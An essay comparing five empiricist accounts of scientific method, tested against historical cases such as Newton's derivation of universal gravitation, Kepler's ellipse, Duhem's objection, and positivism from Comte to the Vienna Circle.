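# Five empiricist accounts of scientific method, tested on cases from the history of science

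## What an account of scientific method has to explain

An account of scientific method is a philosophical theory of how science should work, and especially of how scientists should judge their theories. Five of the most influential are inductivism, positivism, conventionalism, hypothetico-deductivism and Bayesianism. They give rival answers to the question of when scientists should accept a theory, that is, treat it as part of scientific knowledge. An accepted theory appears in textbooks, engineers rely on it, and researchers in neighbouring fields use it without defending it.

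How somebody thought of a theory is a separate question from whether the evidence supports it. Johannes Kepler reached his laws of planetary motion by working through Tycho Brahe's tables of observations. If he had dreamed them instead, astronomers would still have had to ask whether the planets move that way. Philosophers assign the first question to the context of discovery and the second to the context of justification. In the seventeenth century many people hoped that a theory of method would cover both and give scientists mechanical rules for solving problems, but philosophers have since given up that hope. Imre Lakatos observed in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* that modern accounts of method consist of rules for appraising theories already worked out.

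Acceptance is also separate from the choice of what to work on. A physicist can reasonably spend ten years on an idea that nobody accepts yet, the physicist included, because the reward would be large if it came off. Lakatos thought his critics had run appraisal and advice together. In his view it is rational to play a risky game, provided the player is honest about the risk. (He was less relaxed about who pays. He wanted journal editors to turn away papers from failing lines of research, and foundations to refuse them money, so in practice a verdict on a theory does affect who can afford to pursue it.)

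### Deduction, induction and a loaf of bread

In a deductive argument, the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. For example, all bread nourishes people and this is bread, so this will nourish people. An inductive argument gives no such guarantee. Every loaf I have eaten so far has nourished me, so I infer that the next one will too, but it may not. Science seems to need inductive arguments, because a law of nature covers cases that nobody has observed.

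In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume asked what justifies inferring that the next loaf of bread will nourish us because past loaves did. He could think of two kinds of argument. A demonstrative argument, the kind found in geometry, would have to show that the opposite is contradictory, but there is no contradiction in a loaf that looks and feels like bread and fails to nourish. The alternative is to argue from experience that such inferences will keep working because they have worked before. That argument also infers the future from the past, so it assumes what it is supposed to justify. Hume saw the same problem however many loaves we have tried, and asked what reasoning lets us draw a conclusion from a hundred identical loaves that nobody would draw from one.

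Hume wrote that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience, but he claimed that our confidence in it does not rest on an argument. The philosopher Colin Howson remarks that no uncontroversially definitive answer to Hume has ever appeared, and that most people have carried on as though nothing had happened. Philosophers are still trying to find one. De Canson, in a doctoral thesis, rejects both existing Bayesian treatments of the problem and proposes a new one. Anyone who offers an account of scientific method therefore has to explain either what justifies the inductive step or how science can manage without it.

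### Five rules for accepting a theory

Inductivists hold that scientists infer laws from observed facts and should accept a law because the facts support it. Classical inductivists require proof. Lakatos describes them as admitting a proposition into science only if it reports a hard fact or follows from such facts by an infallible generalisation. Later inductivists ask only that the facts make the law highly probable.

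Positivists look first at what a claim is about. They hold that scientists may accept a claim if they can reduce it to statements about observations or test it by observation. They regard anything else a theory says, for instance about hidden objects behind the phenomena, as metaphysics, which may be useful in calculation but isn't part of scientific knowledge.

Conventionalists hold that the facts leave some of the basic principles of science open, and that scientists settle these by convenience. Lakatos describes the result as a system of pigeonholes for sorting facts. On this view, scientists should accept the system that sorts the facts most simply. When facts don't fit, they keep the centre of the system and rearrange the edges. More radical versions of the view also allow them to replace the whole system once it becomes unbearably clumsy. The principles they accept are true by convention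 rather than proved.

Hypothetico-deductivists reverse the inductivist's order. The scientist begins with a hypothesis, which may come from anywhere, deduces what observers should see if it is true, and then looks. In an example from Lakatos, the hypothesis is that a thread breaks whenever the load on it exceeds its tensile strength. To derive a prediction, the scientist also needs auxiliary assumptions, which are further assumptions about instruments or circumstances. Here they are that this thread has a tensile strength of one pound and that the weight on it is two pounds. The scientist can then predict that the thread will break. If it does, the hypothesis has passed a test. On this account, scientists should accept a theory whose predictions keep coming true.

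Karl Popper's version of this view, falsificationism, gives less weight to a passed test. If the hypothesis and the auxiliary assumptions together imply that the thread will break, and it doesn't, at least one of them is false. If it does break, nothing follows about whether the hypothesis is true, and Popper held that no number of such successes makes the hypothesis even probable. In his view, scientists accept a theory only provisionally, and only if it conflicts with some possible observation, predicts something that earlier knowledge gave no reason to expect, and has so far survived attempts to refute it.

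For Bayesians, support is a matter of degree, and the degree is a probability. The rule for revising it is Bayes' theorem:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) P(H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence. P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before anyone takes the evidence into account, and P(H|E) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. P(E|H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The term at the bottom, which John Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* calls the expectedness of the evidence, adds up the two ways in which the evidence could have come about:

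P(E) = P(E|H) P(H) + P(E|not-H) P(not-H)

Suppose a baker suspects that the oven's thermostat is broken and gives that hypothesis a prior of 0.2. Nine batches in ten burn if the thermostat is broken, and three in ten burn even if it works, because the baker sometimes forgets them. When a batch burns, the expectedness of that result is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.42, so the posterior is 0.18/0.42, or about 0.43. The burnt batch has slightly more than doubled the baker's confidence in the hypothesis, but the hypothesis is still more likely to be false than true.

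The same sum is easier to follow in odds. The likelihood of a burnt batch is 0.9 if the thermostat is broken and 0.3 if it isn't. The ratio of these likelihoods, called the Bayes factor, is 3, so each burnt batch multiplies the odds on a broken thermostat by three. Assuming that one batch has no effect on the next, three burnt batches in a row take the odds from 1 to 4 up to 27 to 4, a probability of about 0.87. But a second baker, who trusted the oven and started at a probability of 0.01, would reach only 0.21 after the same three batches.

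A Bayesian can add the rule that scientists should accept a theory once its posterior probability is high enough. Bayes's theorem does not set the threshold, and some Bayesians prefer to report the probability without saying whether the theory should be accepted.

### What the five accounts share

The philosopher Nicholas Maxwell thinks that nearly all such accounts rest on a view he calls standard empiricism. Maxwell (2019) defines it in *A New Task for Philosophy of Science* as the view that science aims at truth, "nothing being presupposed about the truth", and that its basic method is to assess claims to knowledge impartially against the evidence. On this view, the aim stays the same as knowledge grows, though philosophers may disagree about how scientists can reach the truth, or about whether they can reach truths about things nobody can observe. Maxwell takes the aim of science to be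 whatever scientists' actual choices of theory seem to be directed at, which may differ from the aim they announce.

A standard empiricist can accept that evidence alone does not pick out one theory. Scientists may let simplicity, unity or explanatory power influence their choice, and may even favour a particular picture of the world for a while. But they may not permanently accept any thesis about the world independently of evidence. They may therefore prefer the simpler of two theories, as long as they don't take it as known that nature is simple. *What's Wrong With Aim-Oriented Empiricism?* (Maxwell 2015) includes the word "permanently" in the statement of the aim itself, which is an improvement because scientists often presuppose things and later drop them.

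F. A. Muller, one of Maxwell's critics, divided the view into two theses (*In Defence of Constructive Empiricism*, 2004). The first is that science accepts no permanent, substantial metaphysical assumption. The second is that scientists decide between theories exclusively on the evidence, which Muller said no living philosopher of science defends. Maxwell's own wording doesn't require the second thesis, because he leaves room for simplicity. The first thesis is the important one, and it has an obvious appeal. According to *Small-e empiricism Defined and Defended* (2024), all empiricism is based on the idea that only experience can inform us of contingent facts, the facts that could have been otherwise. If that is right, scientists who held a thesis about the world regardless of experience would have no grounds for believing it.

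Scientists themselves often talk this way. Maxwell, in *Does the Scientific Community Misconstrue the Nature of Science?*, quotes Max Planck to the effect that experiments are our only means of knowledge and the rest is poetry, and Henri Poincaré's remark that experiment is "the sole source of truth". Poincaré was a leading conventionalist, which may look odd. There is no inconsistency, though, if the principles that scientists choose for convenience are not truths about the world in the first place. (Maxwell collects these remarks in order to attack the view. He thinks it untenable, because physicists ignore endless contrived rivals that fit the data at least as well as the theories they accept.)

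Maxwell's 2015 and 2019 lists of versions of standard empiricism all include inductivism, positivism, conventionalism and hypothetico-deductivism. One note in the 2019 paper also includes Bayesianism, but another note in the same paper and the 2015 list leave it out. Maxwell includes constructive empiricism, the view that science aims only at theories that are right about what people can observe, but Muller argues that it does not belong on the list.

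The doubt about Bayesianism comes from the priors. *Religious and Scientific Faith in Simplicity* (2008) illustrates it with a sequence observed to run from 1 to 10. The sequence could be the natural numbers or the Niven numbers, which are the whole numbers divisible by the sum of their own digits. The Niven numbers also run from 1 to 10, but then skip 11. Both hypotheses give the observed numbers a likelihood of 1, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the odds don't change. Anyone who favours the natural numbers does so entirely because of a higher prior, and the paper calls the habit of giving simpler theories higher priors an unproved faith.

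Whether that faith breaks Maxwell's rule depends on what a prior is. A Bayesian who gives simple theories a high prior has presupposed something about the world if that prior is a belief that the world is probably simple, but perhaps not if it is only a particular inquirer's starting point. Huemer's *There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning* argues that every inference from evidence depends on background probabilities that neither observation nor logic can justify, and that empiricism therefore fails as a theory of knowledge. A more cautious view is that Bayesianism belongs with the other four accounts as long as its priors involve no claim about the world. Whether they do is easier to judge from priors used on real scientific questions than from number puzzles.

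### How history can count against a rule of method

Rules of method concern what scientists ought to do, so a historical case in which scientists broke a rule may show only that they were wrong. Glymour (1980) noted that Copernicus, Kepler, Newton, Lavoisier, Dalton and Einstein gave no probabilistic arguments for their theories. A Bayesian could plausibly answer that they weighed probabilities without mentioning them. The other possible answer, that they all reasoned badly, is much harder to accept. If most of the best science anyone has done breaks a rule, something is probably wrong with the rule.

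Lakatos turned this idea into a procedure in *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1970). Scientists agree far more about which achievements were good science than about what makes science good, so he first proposed treating those judgements about achievements as data and rejecting any general rule that clashes with them. Popper had challenged psychoanalysts to say in advance what observation would make them abandon their theory, and took their failure to answer as a sign of dishonesty. Lakatos put the same challenge to Newtonians, who could hardly have answered it either. Nobody, including Popper, wanted to call Newtonian physics a fraud, so Popper's demand could not stand as he had stated it.

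This test turned out to be too severe. Every methodology would fail it, including Lakatos's own theory of research programmes, because no body of human judgements is completely rational. So Lakatos made the test comparative. A historian who adopts a methodology can explain part of the history of science as rational by its rules, and must attribute the rest to psychology, politics or accident. The better methodology leaves less good science to be explained by those other causes. For example, a classical inductivist has to exclude phlogiston theory, the old view that burning things give off a substance, from science, since nobody can have proved a false theory. Popper could count it as respectable science that turned out to be false, and Lakatos counted this in Popper's favour.

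Schindler, in *Beyond footnotes*, calls this the maximisation of rational facts and defends it as the best idea in Lakatos's essay. One attraction is that nobody has to derive an "ought" from an "is". The historian only asks which set of norms makes sense of the most history. Schindler admits that the counting is bound to be rough, because some episodes matter more than others and two methodologies may each do well on different episodes.

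The test assumes that most successful science was rational. Few people doubt this, but the philosopher Paul Feyerabend did, and the test can't be used to argue against him.

A more pressing worry is how philosophers choose their cases. *The Logic of Discovery*, a set of lecture notes from the London School of Economics, introduces each method with an episode that makes it look good: Kepler and Tycho's tables for inductivism, Copernicus for conventionalism, Mercury's orbit and the 1919 eclipse for falsificationism. Schindler quotes a dilemma from the philosopher Joseph Pitt. If a philosopher selects a case because it fits the thesis, the case gives the thesis little support. If the philosopher starts from the case instead, it is unreasonable to generalise from one case, or even from two or three.

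Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions, went further and denied that there are neutral historical facts to count, since historians interpret their material from the start. Lakatos agreed that history without some theoretical bias is impossible, but he was not always careful in his own historical accounts. Kuhn used the phrase "philosophy fabricating examples" for work like Lakatos's account of Niels Bohr's 1913 research programme, which includes electron spin even though Lakatos conceded that Bohr may not have thought of it at the time.

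These are good reasons for care, but the cases are still useful because other people can check them against the sources. One of Schindler's examples concerns caloric, the fluid that physicists once identified with heat. The philosopher Stathis Psillos had argued that the theory's supporters explained heat phenomena and derived new predictions without committing themselves to the fluid's reality. Hasok Chang and Kyle Stanford went back to the history and showed that the supporters did commit themselves to it, and philosophers on both sides now widely accept the correction.

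The selection problem is also less serious when a case goes against the people who chose it, because nobody can blame the result on hostile selection. Conventionalists used the Copernican revolution as their main example. They said astronomers gave up Ptolemy's cumbersome earth-centred system for a simpler one with the sun in the middle. Then Kuhn and other historians studied the primary sources and found the Copernican system at least as complex as Ptolemy's. The conventionalist historian Richard Hall replied by listing the respects in which Copernicus's system was simpler. Lakatos was unimpressed, since for any two theories somebody can always define simplicity so that the one they favour is simpler.

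## Newton's law of gravitation and inductivism

Historians damaged the conventionalists' favourite example by looking at it closely. Inductivists have a tougher one in Isaac Newton's law of universal gravitation. According to this law, every body attracts every other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. In modern notation:

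F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Newton published the law in 1687 in the *Principia*. In an essay added to the second edition, he claimed that he had deduced the law from phenomena and generalized it by induction, and he said that hypotheses had no place in experimental philosophy. He is probably the best candidate for a scientist who derived a great theory from facts by following inductive rules.

### Bacon's tables, Mill's methods and Newton's rules

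Francis Bacon set out a detailed inductive method in *Novum Organum* (1620) and used heat to illustrate it. The inquirer draws up three tables. The first lists things that are hot, such as sunlight, flames and quicklime mixed with water. The second lists similar things that aren't hot, such as moonlight, which is paired with sunlight. The third lists cases where heat varies by degree, as when an animal grows hotter with exercise. The inquirer then rejects every candidate cause that the tables rule out. Heat can't be the same thing as light, because moonlight is bright and cold. It can't belong only to the heavens, because fires burn underground. Bacon concluded that heat is a kind of motion in the small parts of bodies, which is roughly right. He applied his method less mechanically than his reputation suggests, since he presented this as a provisional first attempt and knew that his tables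 were incomplete.

John Stuart Mill gave the approach its best-known form in *A System of Logic* (1843). Suppose several guests fall ill after a dinner. If the oysters are the only thing they all ate, the method of agreement points to the oysters. If two guests ate the same meal except that only one had oysters, and only that guest fell ill, the method of difference gives stronger evidence that the oysters were the cause. The method of concomitant variation involves checking whether the guests who ate more oysters were sicker. The method of residues sets aside effects that are already explained, so if the wine accounts for the headaches, something else on the table must account for the fever.

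These methods work only if the true cause is among the candidates considered. Someone who considers only the food will not discover that a waiter with a stomach bug spread the illness. Mill also saw that the methods depend on the assumption that every event has a cause. He thought this assumption was itself a generalisation from experience, which raises Hume's problem again.

Newton's own rules stand at the start of the third and last book of *The Mathematical Principles*. In paraphrase, they are:

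1. Admit no more causes than are both true and sufficient to explain what appears.
2. As far as possible, assign the same causes to the same effects.
3. If a quality doesn't vary in degree, and belongs to every body within reach of experiment, treat it as a quality of all bodies whatsoever.
4. Treat propositions gathered by induction as exactly or very nearly true, whatever contrary hypotheses anyone can imagine, until new phenomena correct them or reveal exceptions.

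Newton took decades to arrive at this list. Smeenk and Schliesser point out in *Newton's Principia* that he called the forerunners of the rules "hypotheses" in the first edition of the *Principia* and only later sorted his hypotheses into rules and phenomena. He also defended Rule 1 with the remark that "Nature is pleased with simplicity", which is a claim about the world and not just a preference for simple theories. Unlike standard empiricists, he didn't keep the two apart.

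### From Kepler's laws to an inverse-square force

According to Kepler's three laws, each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the Sun. Newton began with the second and third laws and checked that they also held for moons. He didn't use the first law, the ellipse, as a premise.

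Jupiter's moons show how good the data were. The outer two known moons take 16.69 and 7.15 days to go round, a ratio of 2.33. If the law of periods holds, their distances from Jupiter should be in the ratio 2.33 to the power of two-thirds, which is 1.76. The astronomer James Pound had measured their greatest apparent distances from the planet with a micrometer, and found 496 and 282 seconds of arc. That ratio is also 1.76. (Newton lists distances for the two inner moons as well, but he calculated those from their periods, so they can't count as a test.)

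The area law gives the direction of the force. A body with no force acting on it moves in a straight line at constant speed, and the line joining it to any fixed point sweeps out equal areas in equal times. A pull directly towards that point keeps the areas equal, but a sideways push would make them unequal. The planets sweep out equal areas around the Sun, so the force on them points towards the Sun.

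The law of periods determines how the strength of the force varies with distance. A body moving in a circle of radius r with period T accelerates towards the centre at 4π²r/T². If T² is proportional to r³, the acceleration is proportional to r/r³, or 1/r².

This compares one planet with another. It doesn't show how the force on a single planet changes as that planet moves nearer to the Sun and further away, and for that Newton had a more delicate check. He proved that if the force on a body in a nearly circular orbit varies as rⁿ, the angle from one aphelion (the point furthest from the Sun) to the next is

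360°/√(3 + n)

For an inverse-square force n is −2, the angle is exactly 360 degrees, and the orbit stays where it is. If n were −2.01, the angle would be 361.8 degrees, and the Earth's aphelion would travel halfway round the sky in a century, which astronomers would have noticed. The aphelia of the planets hardly move, so the exponent is very close to −2.

The Moon fits the inverse-square law less well. The furthest point of its orbit advances by about three degrees a month, which by Newton's formula implies an exponent of about −2.016. Newton attributed the difference to the Sun's pull and neglected it, but his own calculation of the Sun's effect produced only half the motion. Smith, in *Closing the Loop*, notes that Newton seems at one point to have wondered whether the Earth's magnetism supplied the other half. Alexis Clairaut publicly proposed changing the law of gravity, but in 1749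 he calculated the Sun's effect more fully and found that it accounted for the missing half.

Textbooks often present Newton as deriving the inverse-square law from Kepler's ellipse instead. Smeenk and Schliesser explain why that argument would have been fragile. An elliptical orbit requires an inverse-square force if the force points at a focus, but one proportional to distance if it points at the centre. In a nearly circular orbit the focus and the centre almost coincide, so a small error in the observations could lead to a completely different law. With the aphelion check, such an error only makes the exponent slightly wrong.

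### The Moon test

Newton now had a force that holds the Moon in its orbit, and he wanted to show that it was ordinary weight. The Moon takes 27 days, 7 hours and 43 minutes, or 39,343 minutes, to go round the Earth. He put it 60 Earth radii away and took the Earth's circumference from French surveyors as 123,249,600 Paris feet. (A Paris foot is about 32.5 centimetres.) The Moon's orbit is 60 times as long as that, so the Moon covers about 188,000 feet in a minute. In that time its path curves away from a straight line by the square of the distance it has covered, divided by the diameter of its orbit:

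188,000² / 2,354,000,000 ≈ 15 feet

If the Moon stopped in its orbit, it would therefore fall about 15 feet towards the Earth in the first minute. Newton raised the figure slightly, because the Sun offsets about one part in 178 of the Earth's pull on the Moon, and got 15 feet, 1 inch and a little over a line (a twelfth of an inch).

At the Earth's surface, 60 times closer to the centre, an inverse-square force would be 60 × 60 times as strong, so a stone there should fall 3,600 times as far in a minute as the Moon does. But the distance a body falls grows with the square of the time, so in one second the stone should fall 1/3,600 of that, or about 15 feet, the same distance the Moon falls in a minute. Christiaan Huygens had already measured the actual distance with pendulums. At Paris, a pendulum that swings once a second is 3 feet and 8½ lines long, and a body falls π² times half that length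 in a second, which is 15 feet, 1 inch and nearly two lines. Newton's calculated figure differs from this by less than a line.

Agreement this close is suspicious, because the predicted fall depends on the cube of the Moon's distance, and astronomers disagreed about the distance. Ptolemy's 59 Earth radii would have given 14.35 feet, and Tycho's 56½ would have given 12.6. Newton argued that Tycho had misjudged how far the air bends moonlight and that Tycho's corrected figure was about 60½ radii, but this would have given nearly 15½ feet. Whewell, in *History of Physical Astronomy*, thought that choosing among the estimates took judgement and that Newton had good reasons for his choice, but the historian Richard Westfall accused Newton of fudging the data.

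William Harper examined the charge in *Isaac Newton's Scientific Method* (2011), which reconstructs the whole argument for gravitation. He also calculated confidence intervals for the Moon test from six estimates of the Moon's distance and four pendulum measurements. Guicciardini (2013), in *Essay Review of William L. Harper, Isaac Newton's Scientific Method*, objects that these were single best values from different observers, who published no margins of error, so the statistics appear more rigorous than the data allow. The fair conclusion is that the test works to within a few per cent, which is impressive enough for a comparison between the Moon and a pendulum in Paris but does not justify Newton's claim of agreement to the inch.

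Equal accelerations still don't prove that there is only one force. Newton imagined a little moon orbiting just above the mountaintops. If it were stopped, the force that had kept it in orbit would pull it down exactly as fast as a stone falls. If gravity were a separate force that also pulled on it, the little moon would fall twice as fast. But Newton admitted that the little moon might have no weight, and only Rules 1 and 2 exclude that possibility.

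### From the Moon to every body

Newton used Rule 2 to extend the result to Jupiter's moons, Saturn's moons and the planets, because their motions are of the same kind as our Moon's. He then asked whether the pull depends on what a body is made of. He hung two identical wooden boxes from eleven-foot threads, filled one with wood, put an equal weight of gold in the other, and watched them swing together for a long time. He repeated this with silver, lead, glass, sand, salt, water and wheat. He found no difference, and was confident that he would have noticed one as small as one part in a thousand. This is close to Mill's method of difference, since Newton changed only the material and checked whether the motion changed.

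Jupiter's moons provided a test on a larger scale. If the Sun accelerated a moon one part in a thousand more or less than it accelerated Jupiter, the centre of the moon's orbit would shift by one part in two thousand of Jupiter's distance from the Sun. That shift is about a fifth of the distance from Jupiter to the outermost moon then known, so astronomers would have noticed it.

Newton next applied his third law of motion, that every action has an equal and opposite reaction. If the Sun pulls Jupiter, then Jupiter pulls the Sun. So every body both attracts and is attracted, in proportion to its mass. Finally, he used Rule 3 to extend the conclusion from all the bodies anyone had examined to all bodies. Nobody had seen two stones attract each other, but Newton replied that the attraction would be far too small to notice. Henry Cavendish did not measure it between lead balls until 1798.

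Roger Cotes, who edited the second edition of the Principia and admired the book, did not accept Newton's use of the third law to show that the planets pull on the Sun. He objected that if an invisible hand held a planet in its orbit, the reaction would act on the hand and not on the Sun. The objection mattered because in the leading rival theory, René Descartes's, a whirlpool of fine matter pushed the planets round. Newton answered in a letter of 1713 that anyone who objects to an induction must bring an experiment or a phenomenon and not just a hypothesis. Smith identifies this letter as the forerunner of Rule 4. It is a weak answer to Cotes. Newton had chosen the more natural reading of the facts and put the burden of proof on his critics, but he had no phenomenon of his own that showed the planets pulling on the Sun.

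### Duhem's objection

The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that Newton can't have reached his law by generalising Kepler's, because the two are inconsistent. If every body attracts every other, the planets pull on one another and on the Sun, so no planet moves in a perfect ellipse, sweeps out exactly equal areas around the Sun, or obeys the law of periods exactly. In Duhem's words, if Newton's theory is correct then "Kepler's laws are necessarily false". A generalisation should at least agree with the cases it generalises. Karl Popper adopted the argument, and Lakatos accused Newton of having a compartmentalised mind, because he claimed to have derived his laws from Kepler's while knowing that they contradicted Kepler's.

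The contradiction is real but tiny. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so its true mean distance from the Sun is about 0.03 per cent greater than the law of periods implies. The two astronomers whose measurements Newton trusted most, Kepler and Ismaël Boulliau, disagreed about that distance by more than half a per cent.

Duhem based a second objection on the fact that Kepler's laws were good approximations. Many slightly different laws fit Tycho's observations equally well, and each would lead to a different law of force. Newton could therefore choose the version he needed, but the observations didn't require that choice. To derive a law about forces from a law about orbits, he also needed the laws of motion, which had been tested only a few times, and crudely. Duhem concluded that the evidence for gravitation came later, when astronomers compared the consequences of all these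 theories together with all the observations. If so, Newton's method was hypothetico-deductive, and he was wrong to describe it as inductive.

Barra and dos Santos (2017), in *Duhem's Analysis of Newtonian Method and the Logical Priority of Physics over Metaphysics*, show that Duhem got some of the history wrong. For example, he said Newton derived the inverse-square law from the ellipse. Correcting this doesn't answer the objection, because the area law and the law of periods are also inexact.

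### Successive approximation

Smith replies that Newton never claimed that Kepler's laws were exact. The phrase *quam proxime*, "very nearly", occurs 139 times in the *Principia*. Newton took care to prove that his key theorems still hold when their premises are only nearly true. For example, if a planet very nearly sweeps out equal areas, then the force on it points very nearly at the Sun. He could strictly deduce only that the inverse-square law had held very nearly, for the planets, over the century or so of good observations. He then used Rules 3 and 4 to generalize this result to an exact law for all bodies at all times. The exact law implies that Kepler's laws are only approximate, but this doesn't contradict Newton's premises, because he claimed only that Kepler's laws held very nearly.

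Newton also saw the problem long before Duhem did. Around the end of 1684, before most of the *Principia* existed, he wrote that the planets neither move exactly in ellipses nor follow the same orbit twice. He thought that calculating their true motions exactly was probably beyond any human mind.

This explains why he would treat the law as exact when the evidence for it was approximate. If the law is exact, every regular difference between calculation and observation must have a physical cause that the calculation left out. Astronomers can look for the cause, add it to the calculation, and study whatever smaller difference remains. This is Mill's method of residues, with a theory used to calculate the effects that are subtracted.

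Newton's treatment of the Earth's shape is an early example. He calculated how gravity would vary over the surface of a rotating Earth of uniform density, and found that a pendulum that beats seconds would have to be nearly two lines longer at the pole than at the equator. He didn't expect the Earth to match these figures exactly, and planned to use any mismatch to work out how its density changes with depth. Smith says these are the only results in the book that depend on attraction between every particle of matter, so they test the most daring part of the theory. Huygens claimed in 1690 to have evidence that gravity varies less with latitude than Newton's theory implies, and Newton then added a full table of predicted values to the second edition.

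Harper's reply mainly answers the charge that Newton merely picked one approximation out of many. As Barra and dos Santos explain it, Newton proved what would happen under a whole range of laws, rather than only deriving predictions from a favoured law and checking them. He could then use observations to measure which law was right. The periods of the planets and their steady aphelia independently give the same exponent, and the Moon and the pendulum independently give the same strength of gravity at the Earth's surface.

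I think these replies defeat the charge of inconsistency but only part of Duhem's second objection. Smith adds that Newton's theory distinguishes the area law from its competitors. In 1680 astronomers had several other ways of locating a planet on its orbit, all about equally accurate. Newton could show that the area law would be exact if nothing but the Sun pulled on the planet, and nobody could specify such conditions for the others. That is a good reason to prefer the area law, but it comes from the theory that Newton built on that law, and he still needed the laws of motion to build it. His method was very effective at excluding rival exponents, but it did not exclude every other law that somebody might contrive to fit the data.

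The case does not support classical inductivism, which requires proof, because the law that Newton thought he had deduced turned out to be an approximation to Einstein's. It fits better with later versions of inductivism that require only strong support. Rule 4 allows for correction, and Smith points out that the causes astronomers had found by investigating discrepancies were retained when Einstein's theory replaced Newton's.

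### Did Kepler find the ellipse in the data?

Newton's premises came from Kepler, so inductivists also have to show that Kepler got his laws from Tycho's tables. Mill and William Whewell, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, argued about this for years. Whewell held that every induction adds an idea that the facts don't contain. Tycho's tables recorded where Mars appeared in the sky on particular nights, and Kepler added the idea of an ellipse to connect those positions. Whewell called this the colligation of facts.

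Mill replied that when Kepler called the orbit of Mars an ellipse, he only described what was already there. Mill compared him to a sailor who follows a coast all the way round and calls the land an island, which sums up what the sailor saw without inferring anything new. In Mill's view, the induction came afterwards, when Kepler inferred that Mars would keep to the same path in future. Mill accepted that finding the right description takes talent, but he didn't count it as part of the proof.

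The history supports Whewell. Kepler tried and abandoned other curves, including an egg-shaped one, before he settled on the ellipse. The candidates also differed very little. According to Smith, the short axis of Mars's orbit is less than half a per cent shorter than the long one. Newton wrote to Edmond Halley in 1686 that Kepler knew the orbit was oval and "guessed it to be Elliptical". Newton had his own credit to protect, but astronomers in general seem to have accepted the ellipse mainly because Kepler correctly predicted that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun in 1631, which fits the hypothetico-deductive account. The sailor's case also differs from Kepler's, because the sailor did go round an island, whereas Mars, if Newton was right, has never followed an exact ellipse.

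Scientists may also need an idea before they can decide which facts to collect. *The Logic of Discovery* finds that inductivism cannot explain why Kepler studied Tycho's tables rather than, say, tide tables or the behaviour of caterpillars.

Still, Whewell's point is mostly about discovery, and inductivists can apply their rule only to accepting theories. Whewell himself wanted a theory to fit the known facts, predict new ones, and above all explain facts of a different kind from those it was built on. Gravitation was his best example, because a law drawn from the motions of planets and moons also explained the tides and the slow wobble of the Earth's axis.

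### Local facts in place of universal rules

Bacon, Newton and Mill all looked for rules that would work on any subject. John Norton (2026), in *small-e empiricism*, thinks there aren't any. According to Norton's material theory of induction, the justification for an inductive inference comes from a fact about its particular subject. An example from Norton's earlier work compares "Some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples of bismuth do" with "Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples of wax do." The two inferences have the same form, but only the one about bismuth is good. Bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element generally share a melting point, while "wax" covers many different mixtures.

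Newton's rules have the same trouble. He illustrated Rule 2 with examples of effects that share a cause, including the light of a kitchen fire and the light of the Sun. But the fire burns fuel, while the Sun's heat comes from nuclear fusion. Newton therefore applied the same rule correctly to the Moon and a falling stone, and wrongly to the Sun and a kitchen fire. Rule 3 needs similar care. Every body Newton tested had weight in proportion to its mass, and he generalised this to all bodies. But he also inferred that the smallest particles of matter are hard because the bodies we handle are, and physicists no longer think of them that way.

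On Norton's theory, Newton's inference from the Moon to the planets was good because the planets and moons are all massive bodies governed by the same laws of motion. Those facts need evidence of their own, which rests on further facts, and so on. Norton holds that in a mature science the support ultimately comes from experience, and that Hume's problem in its standard forms can't be stated without universal rules of induction. A sceptic will want to know what justified the earliest inferences, when people knew hardly any facts.

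If Norton is right about that, inductivists can avoid the kind of permanent assumption that standard empiricism forbids. They don't need a general thesis that nature is simple, only many limited claims about planets, elements and so on, each of which further evidence could overturn. But they no longer have a method that works for beginners. Anyone can apply Mill's methods to a dinner party, but someone who knows no chemistry can't tell that the inference about bismuth is better than the one about wax. Newton was in the same position with the Sun and the kitchen fire, since nobody in his day knew about nuclear fusion.

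## The reality of atoms and positivism

Newton compared the Sun to a kitchen fire without knowing what the Sun was made of. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers could work out the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the heavenly bodies, but would never find a way to study their chemical composition.

Comte made "positivism" the name of a philosophy. He thought every branch of knowledge goes through three stages. People first explain events by the will of gods, then by abstract forces and essences. In the last, "positive" stage, they stop looking for hidden causes and look instead for laws that connect observable events. Comte excluded the chemistry of the stars from positive astronomy because nobody could collect a sample of a star.

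In 1859, two years after Comte died, the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff proved him wrong. Sodium in a flame gives off yellow light at two very close wavelengths, and sunlight spread out by a prism has two dark lines at the same wavelengths. Kirchhoff shone sunlight through a sodium flame, expecting the flame to fill in the dark lines, but it made them darker. He concluded that sodium vapour absorbs the same colours it emits, and that the Sun's atmosphere must contain sodium. Within a few years astronomers were identifying elements in the stars.

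A positivist can treat this as a small mistake. Comte was wrong about which observations were possible, but the chemistry of the stars entered science only when somebody could test it by observation, as his rule requires. But "could" is ambiguous. If it means "with the instruments and theories we have now", then in 1835 the rule excluded a question that was answered 24 years later. If it means "ever", nobody can say in advance what the rule excludes.

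### Idle concepts and meaningless sentences

Ernst Mach, an Austrian physicist and philosopher, gave positivists a different reason to distrust hidden things. He regarded laws as economical summaries of experience. The law of refraction, for instance, saves us from remembering how light bends in each separate case. In his view, a concept is justified if it helps us make such summaries. Mach complained that no measurement depends on Newton's absolute time, and *Logical Positivism and Logical Empiricism* (2022) quotes him calling it "an idle metaphysical conception". Similarly, he thought atoms might be a convenient aid to thought but saw no reason to believe in them.

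The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers, scientists and mathematicians who met in the 1920s, admired Mach and published their 1929 manifesto through the Ernst Mach Society. But they went further than calling metaphysical conceptions idle. They held that metaphysical sentences are meaningless, and so not even false. In Friedrich Waismann's formula, "the meaning of a sentence is the method of its verification," so a sentence that no experience could verify has no meaning. Rudolf Carnap's best-known example of a meaningless sentence was Martin Heidegger's "The Nothing itself nothings."

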